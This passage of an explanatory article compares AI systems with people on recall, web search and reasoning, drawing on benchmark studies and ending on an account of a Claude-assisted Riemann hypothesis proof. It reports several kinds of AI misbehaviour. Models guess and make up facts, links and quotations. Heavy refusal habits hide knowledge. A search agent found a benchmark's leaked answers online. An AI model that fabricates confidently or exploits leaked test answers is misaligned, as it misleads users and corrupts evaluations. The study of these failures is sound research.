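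The largest models almost certainly know more facts across more subjects than any individual, though this is an inference from how varied the studies' questions are, since the studies didn't give them to people. The models still know less than humanity does collectively. Even one with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field and one genuine piece of work of a computer scientist whose papers had 10 to 50 citations, which the scientist's colleagues could do.

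### Accuracy on short questions

A model that remembers facts on many subjects can still be unreliable. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,000 short questions that a model must answer from its parameters alone. One question is about the exact date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and another is about the university where David Hibbett took his first degree. The researchers started from 4,326 questions by OpenAI and removed duplicates, wrong answers and a surplus of questions about when Colombian towns were founded.

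They sorted the models' replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The table shows five of the thirteen models they tested in 2025, with the share of wrong answers calculated from their figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% |
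| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |

Haas and colleagues chose questions partly because earlier models had got them wrong, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 55% doesn't measure the share of all facts it knew. They also report no human baseline. Most adults would presumably get very few of these questions right without looking them up, and an expert on Algerian painting might know Racim's birthday but few of the other answers. With search and other tools, models scored nearly 100%.

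Newer models do better. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, an online table of benchmark results, shows that as of February 2026, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 scored 74% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69% on OpenAI's original questions. An aggregator is a weak source, but its figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are close to those that Haas and colleagues measured. Even the best model on that list failed to answer about a quarter of the questions correctly. Models from autumn 2026 may score higher.

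Models easily beat typical adults on obscure facts because the adults would know so few of them, but anyone who relied on a model's unaided memory for such facts would often be misled. These scores don't settle whether models also beat human specialists answering questions in their own fields, which is a tougher comparison.

### Why models guess

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Bojie Li gives an example involving a student hacking contest in China. When asked about it in May 2024, GPT-4o correctly indicated that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen real ones.

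*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and benchmarks encourage this behaviour by rewarding a lucky guess more than "I don't know". When a benchmark scores only accuracy, a wrong answer and no answer both get zero. A model that is only 5% sure of someone's birthday therefore scores higher on average by guessing, as a student would in an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers.

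They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and scoring it accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering improves a model's expected score when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and cancelling the *pt* on both sides leaves *p* > *t*. So the model should answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

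With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. At 80%, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

The choice of *t* changes which model looks best. With *t* = 0.5, where an error loses 1 point, the results of Haas and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro about 12 points per 100 questions and Claude Opus 4 about 3. With *t* = 0.75, Gemini falls to −76 and Opus 4 to −30, so both would have scored higher by not answering any questions. The penalty is a little unfair to the models, since nobody had told them about it. Opus 4 overtakes Gemini when *t* rises above about 0.57. A doctor checking a dose would want a high threshold, while someone trying to remember a film's name might accept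 a low one.

Haas and colleagues use a milder correction called the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning, aptly describes abstention under F1 as "neither free nor fatal".

### Knowing when to abstain

A model that often declines to answer isn't necessarily good at identifying the questions it would get wrong. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right when it has to answer them all, and declines 40 when given the option. If it picks those 40 at random, it will still get about half of the other 60 right. If it declines mostly questions it would have got wrong, it might get 48 of the 60 right, or 80%.

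In the test by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 was right on 54% of the questions it attempted, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attempted almost everything. Opus 4 may have been able to answer fewer questions correctly and been good at choosing which ones to attempt, or it may just have been cautious. To find out, a tester would also have to make it answer the questions it declined.

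Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which reports the research organisation's own runs of the benchmark, shows that a short instruction can sharply change how often models decline to answer. Given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction saying that wrong answers carried no penalty and that the model should give its best guess. Across the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. Much of the difference between models was therefore in how willing they were to guess. Bojie Li likewise warns that a habit of refusing can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge in models with heavy safety training.

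There is some evidence that models can selectively decline questions they would get wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that o3 answered 57.0% of its recall questions correctly and was right on 58.2% of those it attempted. GPT-5 was right on 64.3% of its attempts, and its F1 score of 59.7 implies that it answered about 56% of all the questions correctly. By these figures, o3 answered about 41% of all questions incorrectly and GPT-5 about 31%. Per hundred questions, GPT-5 therefore gave about ten fewer wrong answers than o3 and only about one fewer correct answer, which is a good trade. It still answered almost a third of the questions incorrectly, although it could have declined those too.

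None of this shows whether models are better or worse than people at knowing what they don't know. People also bluff, and a fair comparison would need volunteers to answer the same questions under the same penalty. Burnell and colleagues list metacognition, which includes this kind of self-monitoring, among the areas that still lack good benchmarks.

### Keeping a new fact

Suppose a man tells a chatbot in January that he is allergic to penicillin, then asks it in June how to treat a sore throat. The model's parameters haven't changed in between. If the chatbot has a memory feature, the system may have saved a note about the allergy outside the model, and the harness may find that note in June and add it to the context. The model can then take the allergy into account as if he had just mentioned it.

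This works only if the system saved the note, finds it when the man asks about his throat without mentioning allergies, and gives it enough weight in the answer. An outdated note could do harm, for instance if a specialist has since found that he isn't allergic. But the man can inspect and delete a note, unlike information stored in the model's parameters. Whether the AI has "learned" about his allergy depends on whether "the AI" means the model or the system.

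Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage. In the fuller test they describe, a system would have to recall the gist of a story or film it was given earlier, repeat a short text word for word after a delay, and keep applying a user's corrections without a reminder. These tasks are harder than looking up one note because the system can't predict which details somebody will ask about.

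Continual learning means changing a model's parameters as new information arrives. The main danger is that adjusting them for a new fact damages old ones, so a tester has to check both. *Thomson* includes SimpleQA Verified among its tests, which is one way to look for lost knowledge. Bojie Li cites research showing that models retain facts less well over successive rounds of later training. Another problem is that Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store facts at full efficiency, whereas the man mentioned his allergy once. A developer could generate a thousand rewordings of a fact, but would have to decide which remarks to reword and run more training for each batch.

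People need far less repetition to remember something. The review *Visual memory* describes an experiment by the psychologist Lionel Standing in which people looked at 10,000 pictures over three days, for a few seconds each. A week later, they could still tell which pictures they had seen with more than 90% accuracy. In another study, people could recognise photographs of almost all of their classmates 50 years after leaving school. These results show that brief experiences leave lasting memories, but not that people would do well on a test like SimpleQA, because recognising a face is easier than producing a name or a date without a cue. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes memory's capacity as limited mainly by how much a person can take in during a lifetime.

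Burnell and colleagues also list learning among the areas that lack good benchmarks, so the size of this human advantage is uncertain. Memory features reduce the advantage for anything that fits in a note. AI systems have an advantage in sharing what they store. If a hospital corrects a dosage in a shared database, every copy of its AI system can use the new figure immediately, while each doctor has to learn it separately.

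## Searching for information

A system that can look facts up has less need to store them. When search is allowed, a benchmark like SimpleQA Verified measures whether the system can find a page and copy a date from it, which most adults can do too, rather than what the model knows. Testers who want to learn more about a system's ability to search need questions that one or two searches won't answer.

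### From a question to an answer

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such questions about Korea. One starts from a poem discussed in question 29 of the Korean-language section of a June 2018 mock university entrance exam. The searcher has to name the thirteenth poem in the same poet's tenth published collection.

No web page is likely to answer that directly, so the searcher has to split it into smaller queries about the exam, the poet, the tenth book and its table of contents. A.X-4.0, a Korean model, failed at this step on a question about a historical official. It put most of the clues into one long query and got back several plausible names. It never used the clue that would have told them apart and answered "I don't know".

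The searcher then chooses which results to open. For the poem, a bookseller's page with a full contents list is more useful than a blog post quoting a few favourites. A searcher can also find the right source and misread it. One model, asked for the size of a PDF in a polar institute's archive, reached the right part of the archive but gave the size of a neighbouring file.

Then the searcher has to check the candidate answer against every condition in the question. In another case, a model had to find the game in which opponents had the highest batting average against a certain pitcher in 2026. It identified the pitcher, then picked a plausible game without comparing all the games that pitcher played that year.

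A searcher who has found nothing can't tell whether the next query would work, so deciding when to stop is a guess. The final answer should also include how sure the searcher is. On 300 of these questions, GPT-5.5's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 32 percentage points.

In *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) tested an open-source tool that wrote one query, opened the top result and answered from that page. It solved none of 60 hard questions. A version that split each question up, searched repeatedly and kept track of its findings solved 10% of them.

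### How BrowseComp questions work

Those 60 questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that OpenAI researchers published in 2025. The question writers chose an answer first, then listed facts about it until only that answer fitted all of them. Allabadi and colleagues quote one question that asks for a short-lived 1990s TV series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father worked in law enforcement for over thirty years. Anyone given the title can check the cast in a few minutes, but finding the title means going through hundreds of series.

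According to *LakeQA* (2026), the writers also confirmed for each question that up to five simple searches didn't reveal the answer and that leading models of the time failed to find it. If another person could solve the question within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes an independent test of how well people answer these questions. Recruited annotators could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30%. The description of the test omits the number of participants and the number of questions they tried, so the figure could be off by quite a bit.

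The best systems of 2026 score about three times as high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. These figures come from a vendor, and each is the model's best result at any effort setting. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, got a similar 89.0% for Opus 5 in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 86.2% to 91.3%. The Steel.dev leaderboard lists Sol slightly higher, at 92.2%. The differences between the leading models matter little here, since all of them score far above 30%.

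The 30% is the success rate of hired searchers on questions that the writers had made harder whenever a person solved them quickly. It doesn't measure how often people find what they want in ordinary life, where most answers are easier to find, or how well experts search. A film librarian, for example, might do much better on the TV question. Every BrowseComp question also has one short answer, whereas a lot of real research has no answer that a searcher could recognise on sight.

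### Memory and leaked answers

High BrowseComp scores partly reflect what models already know. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5, given four attempts at each question and no tools, got 44.5% of the questions right at least once. A system that already suspects the answer can use the web to confirm it, which is much easier than finding it. The hired searchers presumably started with a likely answer far less often.

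The researchers then let models search a document collection stripped of everything that supported the right answer. Six models averaged 6.2%, down from 26.1% without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the models depend on their own guesses and that fruitless searching misleads them. That may be right, but the instructions also differed. Without tools, the models were told to make their best educated guess, whereas the standard search instructions told them to avoid unsupported speculation. Some of the drop may therefore come from models declining to guess, which is desirable in research.

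A system that searches the web may also find a benchmark's answers there. *Glasseek* (2026) describes an agent that found a public page correcting the spelling of a BrowseComp answer, to "Tobias Smollett", and recognised that the page might be about the question it was working on. The automatic grader still marked the agent's answer wrong. *Glasseek* doesn't measure how much finding answers this way raises BrowseComp scores.

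In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much leaked answers inflated scores on six medical benchmarks. On the benchmark with the worst leaks, an agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online, and when it found one, it was right more than 95% of the time. Overall, leaks inflated scores by at most about 4%. If BrowseComp is similar, leaks explain only a small part of the gap between 90% and 30%, and memory probably explains more.

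### People and systems on fresh questions

Models gain much less from memory when questions are about recent events. Each of the 335 questions in LiveBrowseComp depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test, and no model answered even 2% correctly without tools. With search, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2%, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp. People scored about the same on both tests, so GPT-5.4's lead over them shrank from 42 percentage points to 12. The weakest of the eleven models scored 28.0%, slightly below people. Current products probably do better, because the models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier and the software used to run them lacked the methods that many commercial systems use to manage long searches.

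*EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent, used AI agents to write 800 questions from news that appeared after the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% correctly with tools and 9.0% without. Six people, who could use a browser but no AI, each tried 100 questions, with a limit of two hours per question. They solved 22% and gave up on the rest after the full two hours. Each person therefore spent an average of 156 hours on failed searches, or about four working weeks, and was probably not trying as hard by the end.

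Lee and colleagues made the cleanest of these comparisons because they gave the same 60 questions to four native Korean speakers and GPT-5.5. The people had 30 minutes per question, and GPT-5.5 could make ten searches.

| Questions | People's time per question | People solved | AI system solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | At least 2 hours before giving up | 30% | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| LiveBrowseComp | At least 2 hours before giving up | 31% | 43.2% (GPT-5.4) |
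| EvoBrowseComp | Up to 2 hours | 22% | 46.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| K-BrowseComp, sample of 60 | Up to 30 minutes | 15% | 43.3% (GPT-5.5) |

On the Korean sample, the 95% intervals are about 8% to 26% for the people and 32% to 56% for GPT-5.5. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although four people are weak evidence about Koreans in general.

But the results depend heavily on how testers choose questions. On the 30 human-written questions, GPT-5.5 got 15 right and the human searchers got one. An AI system wrote the other 30, and Lee and colleagues kept only questions that two smaller models failed. There the score was 11 to 8, a difference that could easily be chance. LiveBrowseComp has the opposite bias, because its builders removed any question that one of three people solved within 30 minutes. A tester could make either side look much better just by choosing which easy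 questions to remove.

### Screening studies for a systematic review

In a systematic review, reviewers try to find and combine all the research on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. They run broad searches that may return thousands of papers, then screen the titles and abstracts to discard the irrelevant ones. Missing a relevant paper can change the review's conclusion.

Two numbers describe a screener's performance:

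sensitivity = relevant papers kept / all relevant papers

specificity = irrelevant papers discarded / all irrelevant papers

An AI system that screens papers for a review needs high sensitivity, so that it keeps the relevant papers, and high specificity, so that it excludes the irrelevant ones. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) lists earlier results that vary widely on both measures. In one review, GPT-3.5 had a sensitivity of 95.8% but a specificity of only 11.6%, so it kept almost nine in ten irrelevant papers. GPT-4 had a specificity of 85.5% on the same review, but its sensitivity was lower, at 87.5%. Other studies range from 72.2% sensitivity with 66.1% specificity to 100% sensitivity with at least 85.6% specificity. These results vary too much to support one general statement about how well AI screens papers.

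*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) compares the decisions of human screeners with those of a model trained further for one particular review, using a dataset of 8,277 titles and abstracts. The model discarded 8.82% of the papers that the humans had included (a sensitivity of about 91%) and kept 13.62% of those that they had excluded (a specificity of about 86%).

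Suppose a search returns 10,000 papers, of which 200 are relevant. At those rates, the model would pass on about 182 relevant papers and 1,335 irrelevant ones. A person would then have about 1,500 papers to read instead of 10,000, but would miss 18 relevant ones. That may not matter if the 18 are small studies, but it could ruin the review if they include the only large trial.

The human decisions were also the reference standard in this study, so the people scored 100% on both measures by definition. If a reviewer wrongly discarded a paper and the model kept it, the comparison counted that as the model's mistake. The study therefore measures how closely the model can reproduce a human team's choices, and it can't show whether the model screens better than people do. Individual reviewers do make mistakes, which is why review teams often have two people screen every paper separately and then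 settle their disagreements. Testing whether the model is better than a single reviewer would require scoring both against a more reliable standard, such as decisions that a panel reached after reading the full papers.

### Wrong sources and dead links

Chatbots look much worse in audits of their news answers than they do on BrowseComp. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

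The results varied a lot between systems. Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* puts Gemini's rate at 76%, more than twice that of any other assistant. It also describes invented links, false quotations and a Copilot answer about Portuguese election results that left out the latest election. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports similar results from a Polish replication presented in January 2026. Broadcasters have an interest in findings that make chatbots look bad because they compete with them for audiences, but the problems they describe are specific enough for others to check.

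Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, spent a month asking seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec, with a link for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that the chatbots gave him 839 links. Only 311 led to an actual article, and only 142, about one in six of the total, led to an article that matched the chatbot's summary.

Both audits graded only chatbots, with no comparison group of people answering the same questions at the same speed, so the 45% can't show that people are better. Human journalists also misquote and get figures wrong, and strict graders would find problems in their work. But a person who copies a link from the page she is reading will rarely produce a dead one, so the dead links do look like a weakness of chatbots.

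A fairer audit could use methods from *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which gave people and AI systems the same research tasks. The people had to cite a web address for every claim. Three people attempted each task, and none could give up in the first 30 minutes.

### Finding things in long inputs

Searchers also have to find the relevant passage within a large amount of text. OpenAI reports scores on MRCR v2, a test in which a model must retrieve a particular one of eight very similar items hidden in a long text. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text, but 73.8% with up to a million. The newer GPT-6 Astra fell only from 100% to 96.3%, so the loss of accuracy over long inputs seems to be shrinking fast, at least on this fairly artificial task.

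OpenAI gives no human score. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. A person reading 250 words a minute would take about 50 hours to read that much and would probably forget most of the eight items along the way. But with a search function, they would need only seconds to find any phrase they already knew.

A system may not use the right passage even when its context contains it. *LiveBrowseComp* tracked four models after a search had returned a document that supported the answer. The evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Some models may have used it later, but the result suggests that retrieval tests like MRCR overstate how well models perform in long searches.

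### Speed, coverage, accuracy and judgement

AI systems are almost certainly faster, although few of these studies timed both sides. The four Koreans spent 22 hours on questions they never answered. In the study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the whole screening task took two hours. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed separately from ability, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. The total should also include the time someone spends checking the results. Roy would have saved little time by asking a chatbot for the news if he then had to open every link.

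Finding all the relevant information is a different skill from finding one obscure fact. *AgentFugue* (2026) contrasts BrowseComp with WideSearch, a benchmark in which a system must run many partly separate searches, keep the results organised and avoid omissions. A system can read far more pages than a person in the same time, and in more languages, but that doesn't guarantee it misses less. On *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), which has 423 questions in 13 languages and draws on videos, maps and scanned documents as well as text, the best system scored 31.68%. For about 58% of the questions, none of the five models tested with their own search tools could find the answer. Few people could search in 13 languages, so a fair human comparison would need a team.

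The leading systems are more accurate than hired searchers at finding short, checkable answers to very hard questions, but this advantage doesn't carry over to everyday use. Bean and colleagues' volunteers, for example, did better with their usual sources than with 2024 chatbots. People may also be better at knowing when to give up. The Korean participants left 44 of their 60 questions blank and got 9 of the other 16 right.

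The evidence is weakest on whether AI systems judge sources better than people do. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. According to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the chatbots challenged the false claims more often than the search engines did. But search engines mostly leave users to judge the results, and the test didn't include any users. Someone who knew about the shelling might have rejected the question at once.

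Reporters Without Borders tested the opposite risk by asking chatbots for news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Playtech.ro's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* reports that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude supplied summaries and links and didn't always warn the user, while Meta AI consistently refused. The testers asked for those outlets by name, so the test doesn't show how often a chatbot would choose them for someone who just wanted the news.

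## Reasoning, and how to tell it from recall

Searching works only when somebody has already written the answer down. Otherwise a person or an AI system has to reason from the information at hand, by deduction or induction.

In deduction, the conclusion can't be false if the premises are true. If every airport bus leaves from stand 4 and the next bus goes to the airport, the next bus leaves from stand 4. In induction, the premises only make the conclusion likely. A traveller who has seen six airport buses leave from stand 4 will expect the seventh to leave from there too, but roadworks may move it to another stand. Mathematicians need both. A finished proof is a deduction, but they find proofs by working through examples, spotting patterns and guessing that a trick from one problem will work on a similar one.

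### Right answers, sound steps and human thought

A child who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the steps don't support it. Crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong.

Someone who asks whether AI can reason may want to know whether its answers are right, whether its steps support them, or whether it thinks the way people do. An answer key shows whether the answers are right. A patient reader can check the steps, as can a computer program in mathematics. Whether AI thinks the way people do is the hardest to test and, for most purposes, matters least, since a pocket calculator adds numbers by sound steps that no person uses.

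In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence". She wants researchers to study it with the methods that psychologists use on babies and animals. The interview also covers Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and was usually right, but he failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tried questioners who didn't know the answer. He had been reacting to tiny changes in people's posture. Researchers who suspect that a language model is recalling answers test it in much the same way, by changing something that shouldn't matter to a reasoner and checking whether the score drops.

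### The recall objection

The usual argument against reading high scores as evidence of reasoning goes like this:

1. When an answer resembles something in the training data, the model may have recalled it instead of working it out.
2. The questions in popular tests resemble the training data.
3. So a high score on those tests doesn't show that the model can reason.

This is a good argument that the score is weak evidence of reasoning. It doesn't show that the model can't reason, although people often treat it as if it did. "Resembles" is also a broad term. A physics student who recognises a pendulum problem, remembers the formula and applies it to new numbers is recalling and reasoning at once.

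Some tests use questions that resemble the training data. To separate reasoning from recall, a tester can alter familiar questions so that a memorised answer no longer fits, or use problems that nobody has solved.

### Changing the numbers, the words and the rules

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 grade-school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. All the models they tested did worse when only the numbers changed, though the decline was slight for the strongest ones, such as GPT-4o.

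Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

A model that had memorised the original answer would fail on new numbers, so the small declines for the best models suggest that they had learned a method. The kiwi errors are harder to interpret because school problems rarely include useless details, so a reader may reasonably assume that a detail matters. Some children would surely subtract the five kiwis too, but Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test any people.

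A second Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 discs need 1,023. Models that write out their reasoning did well on medium-sized puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Giving them the solution method in the instructions barely helped.

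Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test partly measured how much text a model could write. A solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, and the models had a budget of about 64,000 tokens. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, and that the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. When he asked models to write a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they did so correctly.

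The length limit can't explain all the failures. At ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 discs, but the models were already failing at around 8 to 10. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the models still had trouble at around 8 discs. But when they removed the impossible river-crossing puzzles, the models easily solved very large ones.

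Small errors may account for much of the collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time has a 77% chance of finishing 8 discs without an error (0.999²⁵⁵), a 36% chance with 10 discs and less than a 2% chance with 12, even though it understands the rules equally well at each size. A person writing out the 1,023 moves for 10 discs by hand would probably make a mistake too, and few people would conclude that she didn't understand the puzzle.

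Shojaee and colleagues' best evidence for recall came from comparing puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, could solve a Hanoi puzzle of 31 moves but failed on a river crossing puzzle of only 11 moves. They suggested that larger river crossings are rare on the web, whereas Hanoi solutions are common. That fits the recall objection well, although a river crossing also has more rules to break at each step.

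Companies have replaced all these models several times, so the scores are out of date. If a model's score drops when testers alter the problems, something other than the problems' logic affected the score. But a steady score doesn't prove reasoning if developers have since trained their models on thousands of altered problems.

Human reasoning also depends on the wording. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right.

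Griggs and Cox (1982), in *The elusive thematic-materials effect in Wason's selection task*, gave students a version of the task about drinking. The cards showed a beer, a Coke, an age of 22 and an age of 16, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three-quarters correctly chose the beer and the 16-year-old. The logic is identical to that of the version with letters and numbers, so the students' success depended on familiar content. They could reason, but not equally well about everything, and the same may be true of a model whose score falls when the wording changes.

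### Problems with known answers and problems without

Mathematics is the best place to look for reasoning that can't be recall, because mathematicians keep track of what nobody has proved. It also has tests that vary in how closely their problems resemble the training data.

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the contestants won. The Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. The problems were new but of a familiar kind, and training for the Olympiad consists largely of learning methods from earlier years.

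Professional mathematicians wrote Tier 4, the hardest set of questions in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, to resemble research. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. OpenAI also commissioned much of the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, which is a reason for some caution about its own model's score. But the rise from 5% to nearly 98% is far too large for the corrections to explain.

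Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that its writer already knows. Epoch AI has also tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, Astra solved 2 of them, or 3%.

Those two solutions are better evidence against simple recall than forty correct answers on FrontierMath, because there was no known solution to remember. The 3% success rate gives a rough idea of how often the method works. But it doesn't show that Astra is worse than mathematicians, who had solved none of the 68 problems when Epoch AI chose them. Some may be too hard for anyone at present, and others may have remained unsolved only because few people had tried them.

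### What the Riemann hypothesis claims

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released what he said was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude, his employer's AI model.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts out as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so the function carries information about the primes. Mathematicians can extend it to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all those other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

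If Riemann was right, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,630, roughly 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays below √*x* × ln(*x*) / 8π for any *x* above 2,657. For one million, that limit is about 550. Computers had checked enormous numbers of zeros without finding an exception, which is good inductive evidence, but only a proof can cover all of the infinitely many zeros.

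### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces long passages of the note. Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simplified "toy" setting, and that he steered the project to the right analogous situation. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

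The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. His method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* that isn't zero everywhere has at most *d* zeros, counting a repeated zero as many times as it repeats. To bound the number of points *N* in a set, one builds such a polynomial with a zero repeated *m* times at each point. Then *m* × *N* can't exceed *d*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*, and a larger *m* gives a tighter bound.

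Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers can't be differentiated. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Claude suggested √*X* links for a sum over numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to one million would need a thousand links. Alpöge says Claude made dozens of contributions like this, and he presents the chain length as the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

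Choosing √*X* looks like induction, a guess by analogy with how repetition works in Stepanov's proof. Writing out the consequences in Lean was deduction. If the account is accurate, Claude did both at a very high level.

The account comes from one person, though, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. He released the proof the day after the company's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, notes that he hasn't disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used, so outsiders can't tell exactly how the work was divided between him and Claude. He also admits he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics. In a footnote, he warns that his description of the parts Claude worked out relies on a machine-written summary and may make no sense.

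Even some well-known details are uncertain. Many reports say that a written version of the proof, which Alpöge called unreadable "slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about that figure.

### What the Lean and Mathlib communities certified

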